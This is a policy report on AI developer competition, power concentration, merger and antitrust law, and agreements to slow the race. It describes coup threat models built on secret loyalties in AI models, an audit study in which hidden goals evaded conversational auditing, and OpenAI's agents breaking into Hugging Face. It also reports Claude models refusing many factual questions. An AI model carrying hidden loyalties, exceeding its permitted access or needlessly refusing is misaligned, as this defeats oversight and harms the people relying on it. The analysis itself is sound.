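- A developer could give its AI a secret loyalty. The AI would behave normally for years while armies and ministries adopted it, then help its maker take over.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that was extremely good at hacking, planning, persuasion or designing weapons. A company's chief executive could then have the equivalent of a huge expert staff that nobody else could see.

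Plotters can combine these routes. Someone with exclusive access could use it to build hidden loyalties into AI that an army was about to buy. Plotters might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

Secret loyalties are the hardest of the three to judge. A crude version appeared in July 2025, when users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about contested subjects. xAI changed the model's instructions after people complained. Users could spot the lookups because Grok displayed its searches, but someone deliberately building in a secret loyalty would avoid leaving such obvious evidence.

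An experiment suggests that a model's hidden goals could be difficult to detect through conversation alone. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

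The three routes have different remedies. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, no matter who asks, that outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, and that several independent groups have access to the most powerful capabilities. A company could adopt the first two even if it had no competitors. The third is much easier with competitors, because each already has powerful capabilities and doesn't need the leader's permission to use them.

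### What rivals supply

Rivals limit a developer's power most obviously by giving its customers an alternative. The Pentagon also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it could turn to them when it fell out with Anthropic, and OpenAI quickly stepped in. Anthropic therefore couldn't impose its terms on the government by refusing to supply it.

Whether that was a good outcome depends on whether the government or the developer needed restraining. Anthropic wanted to restrict what the military could do with Claude. OpenAI said its own agreement included similar limits, but its willingness to step in made Anthropic's refusal less of a problem for the Pentagon. Competition kept the government from depending on one developer, but it also weakened Anthropic's ability to limit how the government used AI.

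Rivals can also help potential victims defend themselves, as in the earlier example of a model that breaks encryption. In October, a bank that feared Anthropic could have used OpenAI's best released model, which was nearly as good as Anthropic's, to look for weaknesses in its own software. This would have protected it less against a model that Anthropic had not released.

Employees have more influence when they can leave for another developer. The founders of Anthropic could act on their objections to OpenAI because investors would fund a competitor. OpenAI's staff could make their board take Altman back in 2023 because Microsoft had offered to hire them. Employees don't always use this influence in favour of caution. Their influence will weaken if AI takes over more of the research. METR found that people still controlled that work at Anthropic, so the company still needs them.

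Rivals have both the expertise and a commercial reason to examine one another's claims. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were more willing than its own to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Researchers at both companies also criticised xAI that July for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. xAI published one the next month, although the criticism may not have been the reason.

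This scrutiny has serious limits. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude because it believed OpenAI had broken its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety tests. Developers normally have only the kind of access to a competitor's model that proved insufficient in the experiment on hidden goals. They also know too little about competitors' unreleased models to warn anyone about them.

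Competition can also weaken outside scrutiny. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's report were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Without competitors, it would have had less reason to hide this evidence, but also less reason to give METR access. Evaluators could probably do more than rivals to detect secret loyalties, but only if developers give them full access and let them publish what they find.

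Financial ties between the companies also weaken rivals as a check on one another. An accusation that ruined Anthropic would cost Google much of its investment and Musk's company a large customer. Either could still expose a plot, but both have more to lose by doing so than an unconnected competitor would.

### More developers, more possible culprits

Every additional developer is also another organisation whose leaders could try to seize power. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of trying, independently of the others, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The chance that a developer seizes power is then 2.5% if there is only one, but the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.975³, or about 7.3%.

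This calculation assumes that rivals do nothing to stop an attempt. If an attempt would succeed 20% of the time against two rivals, 40% against one and 90% against none, the result reverses.

| Developers | Total risk if success stays at 50% | Chance of success if rivals resist | Total risk if rivals resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 7.3% | 20% | 3.0% |
| Two | 4.9% | 40% | 4.0% |
| One | 2.5% | 90% | 4.5% |

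Removing developers leaves fewer that might try to seize power, so it raises the total risk only if each attempt becomes likely enough to succeed to outweigh that reduction. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success with three developers, the chance would have to exceed about 30% with two, or 59% with one, for the total risk to rise. If the chance with three developers were already above about 34%, having only one would be safer even if its attempts always succeeded. The argument for keeping rivals therefore depends on their being able to defeat most attempts.

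Rivals could deter attempts to seize power as well as defeat them, because someone who expects to fail is less likely to try. If a developer without rivals were twice as likely to try, its total risk in the last column would be 9%. But rivals could also provoke an attempt, because a chief executive who feared that another company was about to seize power might try to do it first, and would probably think of this as self-defence.

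The number of developers matters more for misuse that rivals can't undo. If a terrorist used a model to create a dangerous virus, another developer's model might help design a vaccine, but people would already be dying. A terrorist could also choose the developer with the weakest safeguards. Each additional company is another whose security could fail, though Forethought notes that a single large project might attract more serious attempts at theft. The risk of terrorism is therefore a better reason to want few developers than the risk of coups.

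### Governments, foreign developers and chip makers

A government is a stronger check on a company than any competitor. Its police can enter a data centre, disconnect the power and arrest the people in charge. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that an administration will use its powers against a leading developer, though that dispute was over terms of use, not an attempt to seize power. But officials have to notice the danger in time, and they may not if the developer's AI also runs their security systems.

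The danger may also come from the government. Forethought argues that the fewer developers there are, the more closely the American government will work with each, because there is only one president and officials have limited time. A president planning to stay in office illegally would find it easier to take control of one company than of five. Forethought also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, so that work and this argument are not independent evidence for the concern.

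Having more competitors, however, makes refusals less likely to stop a president whose plan needs only one developer's help. Suppose each developer has an even chance of refusing. With one developer, there is a 50% chance that nobody helps. With three that decide independently, the chance is 12.5%. Competitors could still make a difference, but only by acting, for example by exposing the plan or helping other officials resist it. After Anthropic's experience, a developer that refused would also have to expect that the government might punish it and reward its competitors.

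Foreign developers limit what the leader can do abroad more than what it can do at home. If an American company tries to dictate terms to other countries, they can use Chinese open-weight models instead, and those with nuclear weapons have their own means of deterrence. In an American coup, the same models would help citizens and companies somewhat, but government agencies would probably be reluctant to depend on them. Chinese developers are now about four months behind the leader. If the leader's research became ten times faster and theirs did not, that gap would grow to 40 months of progress at today's pace.

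Chip suppliers could prevent a lead from growing by selling to the leader's competitors, and they have good commercial reasons to do so, because a company with one dominant customer has little bargaining power. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, including Google's. Both could stop supplying a developer that tried to seize power, but the chips it already had would keep working. Both also want to sell as many chips as possible, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the slowdown that Amodei proposed, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia is therefore more likely to help a follower catch up than to slow a leader down.

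## Merging developers on purpose

A developer can also choose to leave the race and join a competitor it trusts. Some people who fear the race want governments to combine all the leading developers in one organisation.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

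The clause is hard to apply in a close race. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI would have to step aside only if another developer was likely to build it first. OpenAI can't easily know that without seeing its competitors' unreleased models. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a competitor is careful enough and shares its values.

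OpenAI has never used the clause and doesn't seem to have explained why. For years it had little reason to use it, because it was ahead and AGI looked distant. Neither is clearly true now, and Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety, is an obvious candidate for its help. OpenAI could still argue that it is as close to AGI as Anthropic is, or that nobody has an even chance of building AGI by 2028. Its investors also presumably expect it to compete.

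Before its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI described the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of what kept its incentives in order. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the change, points out that the restructuring removed the cap. The charter survived. Delaware's attorney general set several conditions for not objecting to the restructuring, including that the new for-profit company use the charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the charter.

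These conditions protect the clause only weakly. OpenAI's non-profit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, but that requirement doesn't mention changes to the charter. OpenAI also judges whether a competitor qualifies, so a court would struggle to find that OpenAI had broken the promise.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, set out new principles for OpenAI that don't include the clause. Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) inferred from the omission that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the charter on OpenAI's website still included the clause in late June. In September,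 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm its commitment and describe how it had prepared to honour it.

OpenAI's more recent statements suggest that it has lost interest in the idea. In September, Altman argued that no single lab or country should accumulate outsized power, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 30 November, OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. It wants many companies to succeed and opposes a race with a "sole winner", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. A company that believes this would hesitate to hand its researchers and chips to the leader. The clause still seems to be formally in force, but it probably wouldn't decide what OpenAI did.

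OpenAI would have trouble keeping the promise even if it wanted to. The company would need its non-profit's written approval to sell itself or its main assets, though perhaps not to lend a competitor some researchers. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' profits. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how broadly it interprets "safety and security", so it is unclear whether a decision to stop competing would qualify. If it didn't, the directors would have to weigh the shareholders' interests too. The non-profit's board is not very independent of the company, because nine of its 11 members also sit on the company's board, according to the critical website *OpenAI Report Card*. And OpenAI couldn't force its employees to work for the competitor or take back Microsoft's licence to its technology.

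### Forethought's analysis of a single Western project

OpenAI's clause would combine two developers, while a single project would combine all frontier development in one organisation, usually under a government. In its 2024 research note, Forethought asks what would change if the West had only one AGI project.

The most obvious benefit is that Western companies would stop racing each other. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation might slow the companies without a merger. A single project would also have less reason to publish safety research, since it would have no competitors to outdo.

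Merging American developers could help or hurt them in the race with China. Suppose American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and Chinese ones in 30. The Americans could pause for up to six months near the end, when caution matters most, to make their AI safer and still finish first. If pooling their chips saved them six months, they could pause for up to a year.

But China might merge its own developers in response. If that saved China eight months, it would finish in 22 months, and the American lead would shrink to four. A large American project might also become bureaucratic, and China might try to delay it, for example by blockading Taiwan. And a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, however long its lead.

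Forethought is also unsure whether merging would improve information security, which here mostly means preventing thieves from copying a model's trained parameters. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security, but it would be a more tempting target, and spies might strike before its defences were ready. Some weak points become more numerous as staff and buildings are added, so a very large project could have more of them than several small ones. Forethought suspects that merging would do more to stop less capable thieves than China, which would try harder.

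A single project would concentrate power, but how much depends on its design. It could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could bar it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought has seen no plan it considers robust enough, because a sufficiently powerful project might ignore such rules.

Forethought concludes that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Its own tentative guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, because of the concentration of power. It names several things that could reverse this judgement:

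- Governments might be unable to protect several companies from theft, but able to protect one project.
- Regulation might fail to slow the race between Western companies.
- China might not speed up much in response, perhaps because it lacks chips.
- Someone might design a single project that reliably shares its AI and resists a coup.
- An AI takeover, or the spread of weapons that could end the world, might be likely enough to outweigh the danger from concentrated power.

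Forethought also accepts that centralisation might be inevitable, in which case it would be better to start designing a good project early. But it doubts that centralisation is inevitable, because governments can get involved through contracts and the AI market may be large enough to pay for more than one developer.

People probably disagree most about the last item on the list. Forethought's researchers put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who believed Gan's estimate of 75% could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer a single project.

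Events since 2024 have affected both sides of the argument. Regulation looks less promising now that President Trump has rejected a slowdown and settled for a voluntary accord. But his administration's treatment of Anthropic is a reason to worry about giving one government control of all frontier AI.

### The case for a government project

The best-known argument for a government project is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that the American government would take charge of frontier AI development in some form by 2027 or 2028. He thought the companies could work for the government much as aircraft manufacturers work for the Pentagon, so it wouldn't have to nationalise them.

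Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be an overwhelmingly powerful weapon and argues that no start-up could protect it from a determined foreign state. If China can steal each new model, the United States has no lead and can't spend any time on safety. A government could vet the staff, guard the buildings and prosecute spies, then use part of its lead to make sure its AI was safe. He also thinks it is better for an elected government than a chief executive to control such a weapon, because the American constitution has restrained people in power for more than two centuries.

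His strongest argument is about security. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and found out only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A company that slow to notice its own models' escape could easily miss a careful spy. But government secrecy can fail too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had military guards and remote laboratories, yet one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

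The constitutional argument is weaker, because the two centuries of restraint that Aschenbrenner relies on came before AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse a president's illegal orders.

### An international project

A national project can't end a race between nations. To address this, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making a consortium of states the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. The consortium would put safety first, keep its work highly secure and share the benefits among its members. Companies could still make narrow AI, such as a program that reads X-rays.

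This plan would reduce racing more than a national project could. If the United States and China both belonged to the consortium and trusted the ban, neither would have to fear that the other would reach AGI first. The consortium could then work on safety for years, which the leaders of a national project might think they had no time to do.

The difficulty is getting countries to join and comply. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether a ban is politically feasible. A ban would make cheating more rewarding, because a country that secretly built AGI while everyone else waited would have few competitors. Inspectors could watch the large data centres that frontier training needs, but if training became cheaper, a country could cheat using smaller ones. The host country's army could also seize the consortium's computers.

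OpenAI's leaders raised a similar idea in May 2023, when they suggested that developers could coordinate through a government-led project or a collective limit on the growth of AI's capabilities, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. Their November 2026 proposal is closer to the collective limit. Its first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). If governments could enforce such limits, they might achieve much of the slowdown of a single project while keeping the companies separate.

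### A public developer that joins the race

Governments could also build a careful developer of their own and leave the private ones in place. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some circumstances. More competitors generally make the race more dangerous in their model, but the public developer differs from the others because it puts safety before speed.

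Its entry can slow the others because a private firm races partly out of fear that a careless competitor will win. Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that a firm gains 100 if it builds AGI without a disaster, that every firm loses 400 if there is a disaster, and that the chance of disaster is 20% if a private firm builds AGI. Winning is then worth nothing on average, because the 20% chance of losing 400 cancels the 80% chance of gaining 100. But losing to another private firm means an average loss of 80, so each firm is still 80 better off if it wins.

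Now suppose a public developer enters, and its AGI has only a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Losing to it is worth −20. If a private firm that loses is equally likely to lose to either competitor, losing is worth −50 on average. Winning is then only 50 better than losing, so each firm has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

This works only if the private firms believe the public developer will stay careful. A government could write a commitment to caution into law and would have no shareholders to satisfy, so its promise might be more believable than a company's, especially after Anthropic revised its own promise. But governments change their minds too, and an administration determined to beat China would struggle to convince anyone that its developer would wait.

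The public developer also needs a realistic chance of winning, or private firms will ignore it. Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach, according to the Harris School of Public Policy. Swiss public institutions released an open model called Apertus in 2025, but it is far behind the frontier, so it gives OpenAI little reason to slow down. A public developer that could compete with OpenAI would probably cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

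A public developer would also need chips and researchers that private firms want. Suppose three private firms have 12 units of resources between them and put half, or 6, into speed. A public developer then takes 3 units from them and puts only 1 into speed. If the private firms still put half of their remaining 9 units into speed, the total across all four developers falls to 5.5. But if the extra competitor makes them put in 60%, the total rises to 6.4 and the race gets faster. Whether public entry slows the race therefore depends on how the private firms respond, and the model's results may not hold for real companies.

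### Comparing the four options

| Option | Does racing fall? | Who controls the result? | What outside check remains? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private merger | Yes between the merged companies, but others continue | The merged company's board and owners | Governments and the remaining developers | With difficulty, once the teams and models are combined |
| National project | Yes at home, but racing with other countries may increase | The government, and especially its leader | Courts, the legislature and foreign states | Only if the government gives up control |
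| International project | Yes, if every major power joins and obeys | The member states, under agreed voting rules | Very little, though members can watch one another | Yes, but members would leave with what they had learned |
| Public entrant | Perhaps, if private firms trust its caution | Each developer controls its own AI | Governments and all the private developers | Yes, the government can stop funding it |

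A merger of Anthropic and OpenAI would be the quickest way to create a long lead. On Artificial Analysis's October index, the new company would be well ahead of Google, so it would have time to be more careful. But the merger would not oblige it to use its lead to work on safety, and it would also receive about 86% of business spending on models, by Menlo's estimate.

A national project would remove a more important check than a private merger would, because the government would no longer oversee the developer from outside. The courts and the legislature would have to restrain both the government and the developer, probably without comparable AI of their own.

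In an international project, the members' mutual suspicion could be useful. Chinese engineers would have every reason to report an American attempt to take over the models, and vice versa. But this suspicion would protect the member states from one another better than it would protect everyone else from them. If the members agreed to use their AI against outsiders or their own citizens, no other developer could offer those people an alternative.

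Forethought suggests arrangements between a single project and many separate ones. A central project could do only safety tests and the first stage of training, and be required to share models close to its best with private companies, which would improve and sell them. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second arrangement would be easier to undo, because the companies would keep their own staff and models.

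The public entrant is the easiest of the four main options to abandon, and it could later become the core of a national or international project if the race grew more dangerous. Its main disadvantage is that it would need years to assemble the researchers and models that Anthropic and OpenAI already have. If AGI is only two years away, governments probably can't build a serious competitor before someone else wins.

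## Competition law, mergers and agreements to slow down

A merger of Anthropic and OpenAI would probably be illegal in the United States. American law forbids acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice can sue to block them. The two agencies have much less power over a developer that shuts down without a buyer. Developers that agreed with each other to slow down could also end up in court, because competitors that jointly hold back their products look like a cartel.

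### When one developer buys another

The 2023 Merger Guidelines describe how the FTC and the Justice Department decide which mergers to challenge. Joe Biden's administration wrote them, but the FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told his staff in *Merger Guidelines* (2025) that they still applied. In the FTC's announcement, he said that constantly changing the guidelines undermines the agencies' credibility.

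The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two companies' market shares. The table applies this to Menlo's estimates of business spending on models.

| Merger | Rise in HHI | HHI after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 3,410 | 7,500 |
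| Anthropic and Google | 990 | 5,080 |
| OpenAI and Google | 560 | 4,650 |

If Anthropic bought a competitor with even 1% of this market, the deal would trigger the presumption, because it would raise the concentration index by 2 × 55 × 1 = 110 points, above the threshold of 100. The companies could still try to persuade a judge that the market is wider than Menlo's, or that newcomers would soon restore competition. Goldstein and Salib's argument about fast followers would support the second argument.

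A settlement would be difficult too. According to Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0*, Ferguson is open to settlements but prefers companies to sell complete lines of business to a strong buyer. Anthropic and OpenAI each base nearly everything they sell on a few models, so neither has much it could sell separately.

The presumption also misses some mergers that matter to the race. If Anthropic bought a laboratory with excellent researchers and no customers, the HHI would not change. Under the guidelines, the agencies can object to the loss of a potential competitor, but they would have to show that the laboratory was reasonably likely to enter the market.

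An administration can also choose not to sue. Mondaq's article mentions allegations of political interference in several recent Justice Department merger decisions. States and private parties can bring their own cases, and some have begun to.

### Buying a developer that is failing

A company may be able to buy a competitor that it otherwise couldn't if the competitor is about to collapse. American courts have recognised this "failing-firm defence" since 1930, because a merger may do less harm than a closure. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights*, a review of the third quarter of 2026 that treats the 2023 guidelines as current, gives three conditions:

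- The firm can't pay its debts, or soon won't be able to. Losses and falling sales are not enough.
- It has little or no prospect of recovering through bankruptcy.
- It has searched in good faith for other buyers, and the competitor is the only one available.

OpenAI would not have qualified as a failing firm in late 2026, since investors were still funding it. If it ran out of money, the search for other buyers would probably be the main obstacle to Anthropic or Google acquiring it, because Microsoft, Amazon or SoftBank might want it too. Antitrust agencies expect a failing firm to consider any reasonable offer above its liquidation value, even if a competitor would pay more.

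FTC staff insisted on such a search when Fairfield Medical Center, an Ohio hospital system with an operating loss of more than $37 million in 2025, wanted to join OhioHealth, a larger local competitor. The deal fell through, and in September 2026 Adena Health, which had no hospital in the area, announced that it was buying Fairfield instead.

This requirement offers some protection against the bust that Wheeler fears, in which dominant companies absorb their rivals. But Fairfield had started looking for a buyer in autumn 2024, nearly two years earlier. A hospital still has its buildings after a search that long, but a failing AI developer might have few researchers left by the time it found a buyer that satisfied the FTC. In 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff were ready to leave within a few days. The agencies would also look for the buyer that best preserved competition, which might not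 be the most careful one.

### Deals that stop short of a merger

Microsoft and Google got most of what they wanted from Inflection and Character.AI without buying either company. According to Mondaq's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds In 2026 Annual Update*, companies must report an acquisition of shares or assets before completing it if it is worth more than $535.5 million, or more than $133.9 million if the companies are large enough. Microsoft's reported payment to Inflection was above both figures, but job offers and non-exclusive licences don't usually count as shares or assets under the reporting rules.

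The agencies can challenge a deal that nobody had to report, but they may hear of it only after the staff have moved. A court can't order researchers back to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory. The agencies have asked for public comments on whether companies design such deals to avoid reporting. New rules could take a while, because in February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down the agencies' last expansion of the reporting form.

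Authorities also had to decide whether big technology companies' investments in AI developers counted as mergers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Commission blocked none of the investments described below.

| Deal | Authority | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | CMA, September 2024 | A merger, but Inflection was too weak a competitor for it to matter |
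| Microsoft and Inflection | Commission, September 2024 | Dropped, after the EU's highest court limited the cases that member states can refer |
| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | No jurisdiction, because Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | Not a merger, because Google had not gained material influence |
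| Microsoft and OpenAI | Commission, June 2024 | Not a merger, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | Not a merger, because Microsoft had influence but had not gained control |

The CMA's decision on Inflection is the most useful precedent because it treated a team and its know-how as a business. The CMA could therefore investigate if Google hired most of OpenAI's researchers, even if no shares changed hands, and it could hardly call OpenAI a weak competitor. The decision on Amazon is partly out of date because Anthropic, whose UK sales were then below £70 million a year, has since grown so much that a similar new deal would almost certainly be large enough for the CMA to review.

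In the United States, FTC staff published a report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff warned that the cloud companies could learn their partners' secrets, make it expensive for those partners to switch suppliers, and leave other developers short of chips and engineers, but they didn't decide whether the partnerships were legal. The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but Axios describes this as a safety inquiry, so it may not settle that question either.

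### When a developer closes without a buyer

Competition law doesn't oblige anyone to stay in business. If OpenAI closed, the authorities could only try to keep its competitors from shutting out whoever might replace it.

Competition law can restrict exclusive contracts. Suppose Anthropic took over all the chips that OpenAI had rented and made the cloud companies promise not to supply anyone else. A court could strike down those promises if they shut competitors out of a substantial part of the market. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, set a precedent in AI by barring the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. Google has appealed.

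Access to compute is harder to secure. American courts rarely force a company to deal with a competitor, so a newcomer couldn't count on a court to make Google supply it with chips. Congress could require the large cloud companies to serve all developers on equal terms, much as Korinek and Vipra suggest for a dominant AI developer, but that would help only newcomers that could pay.

Interoperability rules, which make products from different companies work together, would let OpenAI's customers switch suppliers more easily. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers switch to another provider, and from January 2027 it bans them from charging for this. If an AI developer left the market, a similar rule for AI models might spread its customers among more suppliers. The rule might also slow the race by making a head start less valuable. But none of these rules would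 rebuild a team that could compete at the frontier.

### Agreeing to slow down

A joint slowdown could reduce racing without removing any developer. The legal obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which whoever sues must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also benefits competition, for example by improving a product, but they lose if a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefits.

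Under this test, two developers could probably share a warning about a new kind of cyberattack. An agreement to release nothing better for six months would be much riskier, because it would deprive customers of better models, though each company could still decide on its own to slow down. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes roughly this distinction between sharing technical information and coordinating the pace of development.

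Concern for safety might not be a legal defence for an agreement to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that nobody can defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. This is a problem for AI developers, because the main argument for a joint slowdown is that competition makes them careless. They would do better to argue that customers will buy more AI if they can trust it, though that argument is more convincing for a shared testing standard than for a pause.

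Officials have been sceptical that developers need an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division in September, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran it under Biden, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". He may be right about each company's own products, but the danger from racing depends partly on what all the developers do together. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone reduces that danger much less than a common rule would.

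Developers have little official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), and began asking for views on a replacement only in February 2026. A 2014 policy statement covers sharing information about cyber threats, but not about release dates. Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a particular plan. Such a letter wouldn't stop customers from suing, and those who win can collect three times their losses.

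OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Those talks seem to have been about cooperating on safety, not slowing down. AI companies did ask Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

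### The exemption bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already proposed an exemption in July. Schiff's office presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese companies that train their models on the answers of American models. Google and several AI safety advocacy groups endorsed it.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that make such outcomes likely. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction, but wouldn't have to wait for its approval.

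If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that only an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose. That could be difficult because Amodei has written that he wants developers to gain time without giving up commercial advantage, and a plaintiff would surely quote him. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall, perhaps because it let a careless developer catch up.

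The bill has some gaps. It explicitly rules out price fixing, market sharing and boycotts when developers exchange information, but not when they agree to slow down. The Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret, so smaller developers might not learn what the leaders had agreed. The exemption would not protect a merger, because it covers only sharing information or assistance and agreeing to delay or limit AI.

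The bill, S.5105, was with the Senate Judiciary Committee in late July, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). Senators also tried to pass an exemption as part of the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they had secured a place for it earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that the defence bill included the senators' proposal.

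Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and it is unclear whether the final text will include the exemption. If Congress passes neither bill before its new members take office in January, the sponsors will have to start again.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of unnamed antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, under which companies wouldn't need an agreement with one another.

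### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

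These commitments concern how each company supervises itself, so a company can still train models as fast as it likes, release them when it likes and try to buy its competitors. The accord also can't protect a joint slowdown from the Sherman Act, since only Congress can create an exemption. An auditor could still make a later agreement easier to keep by checking whether each company had slowed down.

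### Whether slowdowns and safety rules protect incumbents

Ferguson suspects that the leading developers want protection from competitors. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September. Lina Khan, his predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous products. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Some smaller technology companies fear that an exemption would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

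Trump has made almost the opposite objection, writing that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The same rule is unlikely to both protect the leaders and bankrupt them.

Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its design. Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B. If both agree not to go beyond a certain level of capability, A stops there, B arrives six months later, and the lead disappears. If both agree to work at half speed, B needs 12 months to reach the point where A is now. A cap on capability helps followers, while a limit on speed protects the leader. Amodei, whose company is narrowly ahead on at least one index, proposed limits on the rate of progress, so Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. OpenAI's proposed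 capability thresholds are closer to a cap.

The best reply to Ferguson is that common rules remove a reason to cut corners. A developer that spends an extra month on testing falls behind only if its competitors don't have to do the same. That is true even if the companies that asked for the rule had selfish motives.

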